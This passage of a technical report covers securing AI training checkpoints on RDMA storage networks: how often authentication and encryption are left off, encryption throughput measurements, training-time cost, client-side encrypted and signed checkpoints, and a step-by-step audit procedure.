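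Oracle's example of NVMe/TCP with TLS also admits any host. That is much less dangerous, because the example makes TLS compulsory and a machine without the pre-shared key can't connect. SPDK does not allow TLS on a subsystem that admits any host. An auditor who finds the any-host setting therefore has to check the rest of the configuration before calling the volume open.

Product testing puts little pressure on vendors to support authentication or encryption. In the February 2026 test plan for NVMe/TCP from UNH-IOL, the University of New Hampshire laboratory, the authentication test (added in July 2020) and the TLS test (added in September 2021) are still for information only, not mandatory. The plan's basic connection tests became mandatory about 16 months after its first release. This evidence is limited, since most tests in the plan are for information only and the plan doesn't cover RDMA.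 But it does mean that passing the mandatory tests doesn't show that a product's authentication works.

Windows is an exception to the pattern, because Server 2025 requires signing on outbound connections by default.

On this evidence, an auditor without other information should expect an NFS over RDMA export to accept sys. A typical NVMe over RDMA subsystem probably has no authentication, but that guess is based more on examples and patchy support than on reports from the field. Vendors' reference designs deserve the same suspicion, because if a design's mount options don't name a security flavor, a cluster that copies it gets whatever flavor the client and server negotiate.

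### What internet scans miss

In 2016 the security company Fortinet used Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, to count servers with an open NFS port, according to Softpedia's *Over 18,000 exposed NFS servers found in the US alone* (2016). Loeb (2016) reported 18,843 in the United States, 11,608 in China, 10,744 in France, 7,188 in Germany and 5,269 in Russia, a total of almost 54,000. An open port doesn't mean that a stranger can read the files. The count is also ten years old and doesn't show whether any of the servers used RDMA.

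For block storage, the nearest parallel is iSCSI, which NVMe over Fabrics is gradually replacing. Trend Micro's *More than 13,000 misconfigured iSCSI storage clusters accessible via the public internet* describes how a penetration tester found clusters that had no password. This is stronger evidence than the NFS count because it concerns missing authentication, not just an open port.

There doesn't seem to be a similar count for NVMe. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects records of unwanted traffic, has recorded machines on the internet probing port 4420, the usual NVMe port. The numbers are small, with 45 records in a day for the busiest address, and they don't show what the probes found.

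Even a perfect internet scan would miss most checkpoint stores, because storage networks in training clusters are normally private and a TCP scan gets no response from a storage port that accepts only RoCEv2 or InfiniBand. The scan would find only stores whose isolation has failed, so they can't be a fair sample of the rest.

Scans inside a private network are more useful, but their results can be unreliable. NetApp's *External security tools report NFS alerts* warns that scanners may report every export on an ONTAP system as open to everyone. An administrator should check such an alert against the server's actual export rules before counting it. Surveys of supercomputing centers could provide the missing data, but none seems to cover these settings.

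### Why authentication is missing

DH-HMAC-CHAP runs only when a connection opens, and krb5 keeps direct data placement, so neither should noticeably slow a checkpoint of several terabytes. If speed were the main obstacle to protection, authentication would therefore be common and encryption rare.

The work of managing keys is a more convincing reason for leaving protection off. Myklebust and Lever attribute the continued use of sys partly to the difficulty of giving every client its own key, and the example cluster of 64 hosts and 8 subsystems needs 512 keys just to authenticate its hosts separately. Someone has to create, distribute and replace these keys, and be available when one stops working. Oracle points out that the NVMe specification doesn't define how administrators should share pre-shared keys, so each site has to invent its own method.

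Products also make it hard to turn on protections together:

- Red Hat supports NVMe authentication only over TCP.
- SPDK can't use authentication and TLS on the same connection.
- Oracle's UEK8 kernel supports TLS but can't generate the TLS key through authentication, so an administrator has to copy keys by hand.
- In NetApp's *Can TLS be used with NVMe/TCP on RHEL?*, the answer for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 was that, as of January 2026, the feature was a test preview that might not work as intended.

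Storage networks had security standards before AI clusters existed, and operators often ignored them. In a table of security mechanisms for these networks, DeSanti marks one iSCSI login method as not used in practice, the encryption for Fibre Channel as limited in use, and the central authentication servers for both protocols as obsolete. Publishing a standard for RDMA is unlikely to be enough to change this.

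### Measurements of encrypted storage

Encryption reduces throughput, but good measurements are scarce. There seem to be no recent public figures with both the hardware and the workload specified for NVMe/TCP with TLS, krb5i and krb5p over RDMA, or encrypted SMB Direct. Measurements of related systems give a rough idea of the reduction.

NetApp's *Performance*, part of a technical report on its storage arrays, compares NFS with and without TLS. *RoCE BALBOA*, a paper on an experimental network card, also measures how fast an ordinary processor could encrypt data for RDMA. Chrapek and colleagues built a system that encrypts NVMe data with the cryptographic hardware on a BlueField-3 card. Diamond, Graham and Clark, in *Securing InfiniBand Networks with the Bluefield-2 Data Processing Unit* (2022), tested IPsec on the previous generation of that card.

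| Source | Encrypted traffic | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetApp | NFS with TLS, range of workloads | Arrays with ConnectX-6 Dx or ConnectX-7 cards | Within about 10% of unencrypted NFS |
| NetApp | NFS with TLS, worst case | Arrays without such cards | About 30% slower |
| *RoCE BALBOA* | Gigabyte-sized RDMA buffers, encrypted by the processor | AMD EPYC 7302P, ConnectX-5 | About 3.6 GB/s |
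| Chrapek and colleagues | Large NVMe reads | BlueField-3, 100 Gb/s link | 1–2% slower |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Large NVMe writes | BlueField-3, 100 Gb/s link | 2–3% slower |
| Diamond and colleagues | TCP through an IPsec tunnel | BlueField-2, 100 Gb/s link | Nearly 16 Gb/s |

**NVMe/TCP with TLS.** NetApp's figures for NFS over TCP with TLS are the best available guide, because NVMe/TCP can use the same version of TLS and the same kind of network card. A sensible first assumption is a performance loss of 10% with offload and 30% without. The baseline is unencrypted NFS over TCP, so a cluster that currently uses RDMA would also lose any performance advantage RDMA gives it over TCP. NetApp also warns that encrypted traffic can slow down unencrypted traffic on the same storage node, so encrypting only the checkpoints could still slow down reads of training data.

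An average can also hide failures that occur at scale. *NVMe-TCP performance improvements* (Reinecke, 2025) describes a partner's system that timed out when it used TLS with many controllers. With enough controllers, even the first connection attempt timed out and the system became unusable. Reinecke eventually found the cause and proposed a patch in March 2025. A benchmark with one host and one controller would not have shown the problem, so a test before deployment should use the full number of connections.

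With Kerberos krb5p, the processor encrypts every byte, so the 3.6 GB/s from *RoCE BALBOA* is a useful reference point. The production run in Lockwood's data, split over 64 hosts and 8 storage systems, needs 0.8 GB/s per host and 6.5 GB/s per storage system. At 3.6 GB/s, the hosts could keep up but the storage systems couldn't. Newer servers are probably faster, and *RoCE BALBOA* attributes part of the shortfall in its test to the way the test triggered encryption.

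Integrity checks can add more overhead than encryption. Chrapek and colleagues tested Linux's built-in disk encryption on a single local drive. Encryption alone used about 30% of the processor and did not slow the drive. Adding integrity protection raised processor use to 50% with methods that encrypt and protect integrity in one pass, and to 80% with methods that do these in separate steps. It also cut throughput by as much as half. Kerberos normally uses the slower two-step ciphers, while TLS, SMB and IPsec can all use AES-GCM, which combines the steps. This is another reason to compare krb5p with TLS before choosing it.

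**SMB Direct.** Dell Technologies warns that signing "significantly" reduces network performance in Storage Spaces Direct, while Microsoft calls the slowdown from encryption in newer versions relatively minor. These claims don't really conflict, because Dell refers readers to Microsoft's article about Windows Server 2016, where signing disabled direct placement. Neither company gives a figure, so a site with Server 2022 or later has to measure the slowdown itself.

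**IPsec over RoCEv2.** Diamond and colleagues measured only 16 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s link, but they used TCP on older workstations, without NVIDIA's tuning tool. BlueField-2 hardware has reached nearly 86 Gb/s with RoCEv2 through IPsec, which would cover the 52 Gb/s that each of the 8 storage systems in the example needs.

IPsec unavoidably uses some bandwidth because it makes each packet longer. Diamond and colleagues put the extra headers at up to a little over 100 bytes. At that size, they take up roughly 2.4% of the link when packets carry 4,096 bytes of data, and nearly 9% when they carry 1,024 bytes. This overhead is reason enough to configure large packets.

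BlueField-3's performance is less clear. *RoCE BALBOA* reports that the encryption hardware on BlueField cards can't keep up with the card's full network bandwidth, while Chrapek and colleagues lost only 1–3%. Both results could easily be right, because Chrapek and colleagues used a 100 Gb/s link and BlueField-3 can handle up to 400 Gb/s. They also avoided IPsec, which they say adds latency and lowers throughput, so their figures show what the card's encryption hardware can do without IPsec's overhead.

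The slowdown also depends on the size of each request. In the same study, small random writes lost about 70% of their speed once the system also protected against returning outdated data. Checkpoints are large files, so they would lose far less. The 1–2% loss in the study's training benchmark is a closer estimate, although that benchmark reads training data and doesn't save checkpoints.

### Slow and still unencrypted

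Some reports of very slow encryption describe encryption that wasn't working. In the forum thread *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*, a user set up IPsec on two BlueField-3 cards and saw RDMA fall below 10% of the link's speed. The switch sent a copy of the traffic to a third machine, which showed that the RDMA packets were still unencrypted. NVIDIA's support staff thought the hardware offload had failed.

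A second user described the same result in *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, even after following NVIDIA's instructions. The account is weaker evidence because the user captured packets on the card itself, possibly before the hardware had encrypted them. The user also asked what speed to expect, and NVIDIA replied with links to documentation but gave no figure. Sunil, whose ConnectX-6 Dx card apparently left RoCEv2 unencrypted, also reported a significant slowdown.

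Three forum posts can't show how often this happens, and people with working systems rarely post about them. The posts do show that a drop in speed doesn't prove that traffic is encrypted. They are also poor evidence that IPsec is too slow for RDMA, because none of the three users had confirmed that their RDMA traffic was encrypted.

### What a slower save costs in training time

A 30% loss of storage throughput can slow training by much less than 30%. Suppose a cluster saves a 14 TB checkpoint at 500 GB/s after every 30 minutes of training, and training stops during the save. The save takes 28 seconds. If encryption reduces the speed by 30%, to 350 GB/s, the save takes 40 seconds. The extra 12 seconds are 0.7% of the 30 minutes.

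For a checkpoint of size S, a normal speed B and a fractional loss L:

extra time = (S ÷ B) × L ÷ (1 − L)

The normal speed matters as much as the loss. At 52 GB/s, the rate of the production run in Lockwood's data, the same checkpoint takes 4.5 minutes even without encryption:

| Loss of throughput | Save at 500 GB/s | Extra time, as a share of 30 minutes | Save at 52 GB/s | Extra time, as a share of 30 minutes |
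|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 seconds | None | 4.5 minutes | None |
| 2% | 29 seconds | 0.03% | 4.6 minutes | 0.3% |
| 10% | 31 seconds | 0.2% | 5.0 minutes | 1.7% |
| 30% | 40 seconds | 0.7% | 6.4 minutes | 6.4% |
| 50% | 56 seconds | 1.6% | 9.0 minutes | 15% |

So a fast store can lose a substantial share of its speed with little effect, but the same percentage loss on a slow store causes a significant delay. Saving more often also increases the share of training time lost. At the 9.3-minute interval that MLCommons calculated, the extra 12 seconds would be 2.2% of training time.

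On a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, even 0.7% is like leaving 107 of them idle. An operator might still think protecting the weights is worth that, particularly as better network cards could reduce the loss to 10% or less.

The times in the table are calculated as if encryption slowed the whole save by the stated percentage. If the drives are the slowest part of the system, the network and processors have spare capacity, and encryption might add no time. Encryption can also add more time than the table shows. At 500 GB/s, each of 8 storage systems receives 62.5 GB/s. If each system's processors could decrypt only 3.6 GB/s, as in the *RoCE BALBOA* test, the save would take about 8 minutes instead of 28 seconds. A real storage server would have more processing power, but this extreme case shows why a fast store needs encryption in its network cards.

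### Saving in the background

Many training systems save checkpoints asynchronously. Training pauses only while each machine copies its shard from GPU memory to main memory or a local drive. It then continues while a background process encrypts the copy and sends it to shared storage. The production runs in Lockwood's data seem to work roughly like this.

Encryption then doesn't lengthen the pause. It delays training only if one upload is still running when the next is due. Uploading 14 TB within 30 minutes requires 7.8 GB/s across the whole cluster. If encryption halved the cluster's throughput of 52 GB/s, the upload would still finish in 9 minutes. If it cut throughput by 90%, as in the failed IPsec setup, the upload would take 45 minutes and checkpoints would pile up.

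Some smaller drawbacks remain. If a processor does the encryption, it has less time for other work, such as preparing training data. Each of the 64 hosts also has to keep its 219 GB shard in memory or on a local drive until the upload finishes.

A slower upload also leaves the newest checkpoint at risk for longer, because the only complete copy is on the training machines until the upload finishes. A 30% drop in throughput from 52 GB/s lengthens that period from 4.5 to 6.4 minutes. A failure that destroys the local copies during the extra two minutes should be rare, but training would then have to resume from the previous checkpoint and repeat about 35 minutes of work instead of about 5.

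Checkpoints can't be loaded in the background, because training can't resume until the weights arrive. Meta's Llama 3 cluster failed about 8 times a day. If every restart loaded one 14 TB checkpoint from shared storage, a 30% loss of throughput would add about a minute and a half of loading time a day at 500 GB/s, and 15 minutes, or about 1% of the day, at 52 GB/s. The actual delay is probably shorter, since machines can recover from most failures with their local copies.

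When a whole cluster restarts, many machines reconnect to storage at once. NetApp warns that each must complete a full TLS handshake, and that the work increases if the storage system also checks every client's certificate. Operators should measure how long both a save and a restart of the whole cluster take.

### The case for relying on isolation

Some operators leave all these protections off because only the training machines and the storage can reach the storage network. For some clusters this is a serious argument.

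Suppose a company trains a single model on its own cluster in a locked building. The storage network has its own switches and no route to the internet. If it uses InfiniBand, the administrator has partitioned it and, as NVIDIA recommends, restricted which machines can take over as subnet manager. An attacker would have to take over a training machine or a storage server to get onto this network. A training machine already has part of the model in memory and permission to load the rest, so encrypting its traffic wouldn't keep the weights from the attacker. Authentication wouldn't either, because the attacker would have the machine's key.

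The protections can themselves stop training. An expired Kerberos ticket can make an overnight save fail, and Reinecke's case shows that TLS can make a large system unusable. The company might get more security by spending the same effort on keeping attackers off the training machines.

The argument has some historical support. Diamond and colleagues write that InfiniBand's developers mostly ignored its known weaknesses because they assumed that data centers were physically secure. Six of the ten fastest supercomputers used InfiniBand at the time. No one has yet publicly reported the theft of a checkpoint over any of the three protocols.

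### Where isolation falls short

The argument depends on every machine on the network having a right to every checkpoint, which isn't true on a shared cluster. A compromised machine may be entitled to one team's checkpoints, but with sys exports or open NVMe volumes it can reach everyone's. SNIA's *Security of Data on NVMe over Fabrics* (2021) describes network security as especially relevant to shared infrastructure. Even a company with a single team is likely to have monitoring servers, backup machines or old test machines on the storage network that don't need the weights and could be easier to break into than a training machine.

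Isolation can also fail unnoticed, because a new cable or a mistaken routing rule can connect the storage network to another one without disrupting anything. A storage server with authentication would still reject unauthorized clients. *SoK* (2016), a survey of common traps in protocol design, identifies leaving out authentication and relying on network isolation as the typical mistake administrators make with iSCSI, and notes that many setup guides recommend configuring it without authentication. Most owners of the 13,000 open iSCSI clusters probably did not intend to put them on the internet.

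The lack of known thefts doesn't settle much either, because a theft from an open store looks like normal use.

It is therefore reasonable to rely on isolation instead of encryption when one team uses the cluster and the operator controls every switch. Authentication is still worth using, because it barely reduces throughput and limits the damage when the isolation fails. If a storage product can't authenticate hosts over RDMA, isolation may be the only protection left, so the operator should regularly check which machines can actually reach the storage.

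## Encrypting and signing checkpoints before they are stored

If an operator can't protect the connection to the storage system, each training machine can encrypt its part of the checkpoint before sending it. A signed list of the files lets the machines detect changes when they load the checkpoint. This works with all three protocols and keeps direct data placement, because the network and the storage system only handle encrypted data. It doesn't stop an attacker from deleting checkpoints or protect the weights from someone who controls a training machine.

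### Saving a checkpoint

Suppose 1,000 machines save a 14 TB checkpoint, so each has a shard of 14 GB. They need a key service, a server that stores keys and releases them only to authorized programs. A save could go like this:

1. The training job proves its identity to the key service over an ordinary TLS connection and gets a new key for this checkpoint.
2. Each machine encrypts its shard with an authenticated cipher such as AES-GCM, which hides the data and also produces a check value called a tag.
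3. Each machine hashes the encrypted shard, writes the shard to storage and sends the hash to a coordinator.
4. The coordinator writes a manifest with the hash of every shard, the name of the training run, the training step and a version number that rises with each save.
5. The coordinator signs the manifest with a private key and stores it beside the shards.
6. When everything is in storage, the coordinator records the version number and the manifest's hash in a place that the storage system can't change.

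The tags can't replace the signature, because every machine with the encryption key can produce valid tags. Only the holder of the private key can sign a manifest. That key should stay off the training machines, perhaps in a separate service or a hardware device.

A machine normally encrypts its shard in chunks, since AES-GCM can encrypt only about 64 GiB per message. To stop an attacker from swapping chunks, the machine can include each chunk's position, shard number and version in the associated data, which AES-GCM authenticates but doesn't encrypt. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs for Secure, Policy-Based Access* (Lemes-Perera, Alarcon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to tie the dimensions of astronomical images to their encrypted pixels.

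AES-GCM also needs a different nonce for every chunk under the same key. If the machines choose 96-bit nonces at random, the chance of a repeat among N chunks is roughly:

P ≈ N² ÷ (2 × 2⁹⁶)

A 14 TB checkpoint split into 2 MiB chunks has about 6.7 million chunks, and the chance that two of them get the same random nonce is about 3 in 10¹⁶. But a run that saved every 40 minutes with one key would encrypt 2³² chunks in about 18 days. The US standards agency NIST recommends changing the key around that number, according to Lemes-Perera and colleagues. Using a new key for each checkpoint avoids the problem.

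The key service doesn't have to store all these keys. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each tensor, or block of weights, with its own random key. A master key encrypts the random keys, so the file can store them safely.

### Loading it again

A restore should check everything before the training software interprets any of the data:

1. The training job verifies the manifest's signature with a public key that it didn't get from the storage system.
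2. It compares the version number and the manifest's hash with the trusted record.
3. Each machine copies its encrypted shard into its own memory, closes that memory to remote access and compares the copy's hash with the manifest.
4. Each machine gets the decryption key, decrypts the shard and checks the tags.
5. The training software parses the shard and loads the weights.

In step 3, the machine has to hash the same copy it will load. Otherwise, a compromised storage system could supply the real file for the check and a false one afterwards. Hashing the copy in memory also detects the forged RDMA data that Taranov and colleagues placed in a client's buffer while the stored file stayed correct.

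The checks come before parsing because a malicious file can exploit bugs in the software that parses it. Formats that can't carry code, such as safetensors, reduce this risk but don't remove it, because their parsers can still have bugs. For example, *Tensorizer .tensors Cross-Tensor OOB Read / Uninitialized Heap Disclosure* reports that a malicious file could make one model loader return unrelated data from memory as weights.

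The manifest should cover every file, including small ones. PyTorch's distributed checkpoints have traditionally kept their index in a pickle file, so an attacker who could replace only the index might still be able to run code.

A cluster may also restart with a different number of machines, each of which then needs pieces of several old shards. If each shard has only one hash, a machine would have to read the whole shard to check a small piece of it. Listing a hash for each chunk avoids this.

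### Catching an old version

Only the trusted record can reveal a rollback, because an old checkpoint's signature, hashes and tags are all still valid. The record is tiny, so it can be kept in the key service or in a small database with its own administrator. The coordinator must update the record last, so that if a machine fails halfway through a save, the record still points to the previous complete checkpoint.

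Engineers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint on purpose, for instance after training becomes unstable. They need an authorized way to do this, such as a signed entry in the record that names the older version. A general option to ignore the version check would also let an attacker substitute an older checkpoint.

### How long encryption takes

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that one core of an Intel Xeon 6767P can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. For one machine's shard:

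14 GB ÷ 13.9 GB/s ≈ 1 second

The software matters as much as the processor. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a change to Google's cryptography library, compares new and old code on several server processors:

| Processor | New code, one core | Time for 14 GB | Old code, one core | Time for 14 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Emerald Rapids | 14.0 GB/s | 1.0 seconds | 5.2 GB/s | 2.7 seconds |
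| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 12.7 GB/s | 1.1 seconds | 4.8 GB/s | 2.9 seconds |
| AMD Genoa | 10.1 GB/s | 1.4 seconds | 4.2 GB/s | 3.3 seconds |

These rates are for 16 KB messages, which fit in the processor's fast cache. A shard comes from main memory, so encrypting it may be slower. When Zhu and colleagues saved a tensor of about 300 MiB, the encryption itself ran at about 7 GB/s. At that rate, encrypting 14 GB would take 2 seconds.

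Their software still took about 62% longer to save an encrypted model from PyTorch than an unencrypted one. For the 300 MiB tensor, copying data in memory caused 78% of the extra time and encryption 22%. Encrypting small chunks in place should avoid most of the copying.

Hashing could take longer than encryption. If one core hashes 2 GB/s, a plausible rate for SHA-256 on a recent server, a 14 GB shard takes 7 seconds. Eight cores working on separate chunks would need less than 1 second.

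With only 64 machines, each shard is 219 GB, and encrypting it takes 16 seconds on one core. That is less than 1% of a 30-minute interval between saves, and more cores would shorten it. Training can continue while the machines encrypt in the background. PyTorch's asynchronous save supports this by separating the local copy from the upload.

Storage systems also do less work than they would with an encrypted connection, because they don't have to decrypt anything. But they can't usefully compress or deduplicate encrypted data, so any compression has to happen on the training machine before encryption.

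### The conflict with direct GPU transfers

As with krb5p, encrypting on the processor rules out GPUDirect Storage, the direct path between GPU memory and storage. NVIDIA's guide to the feature lists client-side encryption among the functions that require a copy in system memory. The software can then copy the data through the processor, or return an error if the administrator hasn't allowed this fallback.

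Many training systems lose little by giving up the direct path for checkpoints, because they already save in the background from a copy in main memory. The conflict matters more for systems that save straight from the GPU, and for restores, because training has to wait for them.

The GPU could do the encryption instead, since NVIDIA's guide allows direct transfers when any processing happens on the GPU. In tests by Lemes-Perera and colleagues, an H100 GPU decrypted and checked about 600 MB in 0.026 seconds, a rate of 23 GB/s. At that rate, a machine with eight GPUs could process a 14 GB shard in under 0.1 seconds.

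That figure excludes moving the data. Opening an encrypted 3.4 GB file took 8.0 seconds in total, compared with 1.5 seconds for an unencrypted one, so the complete software was much slower than a single processor core. The software also passed the data through main memory, so the test doesn't show how fast encryption on the direct path could be. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) identifies getting the keys to the GPU safely as another obstacle.

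For now, encrypting on the processor is more practical. An operator who needs the direct path can use IPsec in the network card, but the storage system then receives the weights unencrypted.

### Tools that cover part of the job

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, is the closest thing to a standard for the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in a model. OMS works with models of any format and size, so it can cover encrypted shards.

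OMS doesn't encrypt anything. As of June 2025, it also didn't yet support custom fields, and its developers still planned to add details such as the model version. An operator can work around this by writing the training step and version number in a small text file and signing that file along with the shards. The trusted record still has to be kept separately.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. This shows that signing works for released models, but a training run has to sign a new checkpoint every few minutes or hours without a person approving each one.

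CryptoTensors extends safetensors with encryption and a signature. Two details of the design need care:

- **Unencrypted files.** The loader treats a file without encryption fields as an ordinary safetensors file. An attacker could therefore replace an encrypted file with an unencrypted one, unless other software rejects it.
- **Signing keys.** The loader finds the signing key through information in the file's own header. It must accept only keys that the operator already trusts, or an attacker could sign a false file with their own key.

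The format also leaves tensor names and shapes readable, which reveals much of the model's architecture. Encrypting whole shards hides these details. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only the most sensitive tensors to save time, but this is a poor choice for a secret model because a thief would still get the rest of the weights.

The cloud company CoreWeave offers encryption in tensorizer, a tool for loading models quickly. According to tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption*, it reaches 31 GiB/s on about 26 cores, and it rejects unencrypted weights when the user asks for decryption. It doesn't authenticate the names and shapes of tensors or detect when someone reorders or removes chunks. It mainly loads finished models to run them, as in vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*, rather than saving training checkpoints.

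PyTorch's distributed checkpoint library handles sharded training checkpoints but has no built-in encryption. One of its source files provides a place to add a step "such as compression or encryption", but it includes only compression, and everything in the file is marked as experimental. An operator could add encryption there, sign the result with OMS and keep the version record separately, but would have to maintain and test the combination.

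### What each part stops

| Attack | Encryption | Signed manifest | Trusted version record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights on the network or in storage | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Altering a shard | Detects it, unless the attacker has the key | Detects it | No effect |
| Mixing shards from different saves | Detects it if the associated data includes the version | Detects it | No effect |
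| Restoring a complete old checkpoint | No effect | No effect | Detects it |
| Deleting a checkpoint | No effect | Shows which files are missing | Shows which version is missing |
| Controlling a training machine | Little effect on that machine's own run | Little effect | Little effect |

The keys, like the checkpoints, need a backup that an attacker can't reach, because losing the keys makes every encrypted checkpoint useless. The key service also has to be running before a cluster can restart from an encrypted checkpoint.

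An attacker on a training machine can read weights from memory before the machine encrypts them. They can also give the coordinator a false shard with a matching hash, and the coordinator will sign it. A valid signature therefore proves only that the training job saved the data, which may still be wrong.

On a shared cluster, separate keys can still limit the damage from a compromised machine. If the key service gives each job only its own team's keys, the machine can't decrypt other teams' checkpoints, even on an NFS export that accepts sys.

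Confidential computing, which encrypts the memory of a running virtual machine and its GPUs, can also hide the weights from whoever operates the physical machine. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from an attacker who breaks into the training job, because the job has to be able to read them.

### Why encryption at rest isn't enough

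Many storage vendors advertise encryption at rest. The storage system encrypts data as it writes to its drives and decrypts the data when a client reads it. This protects the checkpoint if someone steals a drive or the operator discards one without erasing it.

Encryption done by the storage system doesn't protect checkpoints from a client that the system accepts. An attacker who connects to an open NVMe subsystem, or to an NFS export that accepts sys authentication, gets decrypted data just as a training machine would. A longer key or a separate key for each volume doesn't help, because the storage system has the keys and uses them for every request it accepts. The weights also cross the network unencrypted unless something else protects the connection.

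With disk encryption on the training machine, Linux encrypts blocks before sending them to a remote NVMe volume, so an attacker who connects to the volume gets only encrypted data. This suits a volume that belongs to one machine, but by itself it doesn't detect when blocks are replaced with older versions, and ordinary disk encryption doesn't reliably detect altered blocks either.

A data sheet that lists AES-256 encryption could describe either arrangement. The buyer should ask which machine has the key, and whether a client without it would receive readable data.

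## Checking whether a checkpoint store is protected

An audit has to test live connections as well as read settings, because a checkpoint can cross the network unencrypted even when the settings look correct. The six steps below work for all three protocols. Auditors should run the tests only on systems they own or have permission to test, using a spare volume or directory with no real checkpoints.

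### Step 1: List every path to the checkpoints

The auditor picks a recent checkpoint and finds every path to it. Training jobs save and restore it, but evaluation machines may also read it, and a backup job may copy it to another site. If a file server keeps its data on a remote array, the connection between the two is another path. For each path, the auditor records the machines at both ends, their addresses, the account that makes the requests and the protocol.

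On a Linux NFS server, the auditor should use the `exportfs` command to see the active exports, because the main settings file, /etc/exports, may not match them. According to *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for this file, the server also reads files in /etc/exports.d, and changes take effect only after a reload or restart. Exports with the pnfs option need extra attention because clients can bypass the server and access the storage devices directly.

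### Step 2: Record the transport in use

A cluster designed for RDMA may be using TCP. For example, an NFS version 4 client on Linux uses TCP unless the mount options specify another transport, according to the manual page *nfs(5)*.

| Protocol | Where to look | Sign of RDMA |
|---|---|---|
| NVMe | `nvme list-subsys` on the Linux host | "rdma" beside the connection |
| NFS | `mount` on the Linux client | proto=rdma |
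| SMB | SMB Direct counters in Windows, during a large copy | High RDMA read or write rates |

On Windows, this check needs active traffic. NVIDIA's *Storage Protocols* warns that idle sessions expire, so the list of SMB connections may be empty when nothing is being copied. The command in Microsoft's *Get-SmbMultichannelConnection* shows whether the client's network card supports RDMA, but a card that does may still be using TCP. The counters are better evidence that RDMA is in use. NVIDIA's *Management Utilities* also describes a tool, NdkStat, that lists the RDMA connections Windows has open.

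### Step 3: Compare the settings at both ends

The auditor decides which protections each path needs, then compares the settings with that list. This table assumes that the path needs encryption wherever the protocol offers it:

| Protocol | What to inspect | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVMe | Subsystem's list of hosts | Named hosts only, each with its own key | Any host allowed, or a host without a key |
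| NVMe | Host's kernel log | "authenticated with hash" | Volume available, but no such line |
| NVMe over TCP | Discovery entry | TLS 1.3, and a secure channel required | "sectype: none" or "treq: not specified" |
| NFS | Active exports | sec=krb5p only | sys in the list, or no sec option |
| NFS | Client's mount options | sec=krb5p | sec=sys |
| NFS over TCP with TLS | Export's xprtsec option | Only tls or mtls | none in the list, or no xprtsec option |
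| SMB | Server and share | EncryptData on for either, and RejectUnencryptedAccess on | EncryptData off for both, or RejectUnencryptedAccess off |
| SMB | Client's policy or mapped drive | Encryption required | Client leaves the choice to the server |

The auditor has to check the key for every NVMe host. In Reinecke's Linux subsystem code, authentication doesn't run if the subsystem is set to admit any host or if the connecting host's entry has no key. An attacker could therefore get in by copying the NQN of a host without a key.

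A volume can appear on the host even if its connection is unprotected. Red Hat's instructions for authentication and for TLS both end by listing the available drives, but the same drives would appear without either protection. The kernel log is more useful because it can record authentication. *NVMe/TCP In-Band Authentication*, a guide from the storage vendor Lightbits Labs, shows a log line that does this and names the hash function and Diffie-Hellman group. The guide covers TCP, but Linux should log the same line over RDMA.

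NetApp's *Set up TLS secure channel for NVMe/TCP* gives one command that shows a host's settings and another that shows its current connection. The second is the one to rely on, because it shows the connection's TLS key type and cipher. On a Linux host, the connection's tls_key entry is empty if TLS isn't active.

An unprotected NFS mount can be easy to spot from its options. For example, a test file for monitoring software, published by AlmaLinux, includes a mount with both proto=rdma and sec=sys. Errors in the exports file are harder to see. Red Hat's *Deploying an NFS server* gives the example of a stray space between a client's name and its options, which limits that client to read-only access but lets every other machine read and write.

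### Step 4: Try to connect without credentials

The test machine should have network access to the storage but no valid key, ticket or password. Its attempts to connect should fail, and the auditor then has to confirm that they failed because it lacked valid credentials.

When Oracle tried to connect to a protected NVMe subsystem without a key, the error was "no controller found: failed to write to nvme-fabrics device". This error doesn't mention authentication, and a wrong address might produce a similar one. The auditor should connect again from the same machine with a valid test key. If only the second attempt works, the subsystem is checking keys.

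A test machine may still be able to list the subsystems, because Linux doesn't require authentication for discovery. The list reveals their NQNs, but it doesn't mean that authentication on the volumes has failed.

For NFS, the auditor tries to mount the export with sec=sys, which should fail if the export requires Kerberos. A user without a ticket should also be unable to read the test file through a Kerberos mount. Two details can spoil the test:

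- **The machine's address.** If an export has one entry for a single machine and another for the whole network, Linux applies the first to that machine. The test machine should match the same entry as the training machines.
- **Existing mounts.** By default, a Linux client that mounts the same export twice applies the first mount's options to both. The test machine should start with no mounts of that export.

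For SMB, the auditor tries to open the test file from a client that can't encrypt. The client should receive an "Access denied" error, and according to Microsoft, the server should log event 1003. If the file opens, the share doesn't enforce encryption. The server should also deny access to an account with no rights to the share.

### Step 5: Capture a harmless file in transit

The auditor fills a file of about 100 MB with many copies of an unusual phrase, copies it to the store and searches the captured traffic for the phrase. If the phrase is there, the path isn't encrypted. Because the phrase is repeated, even a partial capture should contain it if the path is unencrypted.

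The best place to capture traffic is a separate machine that receives a copy of it from the switch. An ordinary capture on the training machine misses RDMA packets because they bypass the operating system. NVIDIA's *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer* explains how to capture them from the RDMA device instead, though this can slow the traffic. With IPsec, a capture from the device might also show packets before the card encrypts them.

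NVIDIA's capture tool for Windows keeps only about 10 MB by default and discards older data. On ConnectX-5 and later cards divided into virtual cards, its Ethernet capture misses the virtual cards' traffic.

A missing phrase counts as a pass only if the phrase would have been visible in the capture without encryption. To confirm this, the auditor should first send the same file over an unprotected test connection and check that the phrase appears. The auditor should also test a restore by reading the file on a machine that doesn't already have it in memory.

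The auditor should expect readable data with krb5i or SMB signing. If the training software encrypts checkpoints before saving them, the test file will still be readable on an unencrypted connection. In that case, the auditor should also save a small dummy model with the real training software and search for its known contents.

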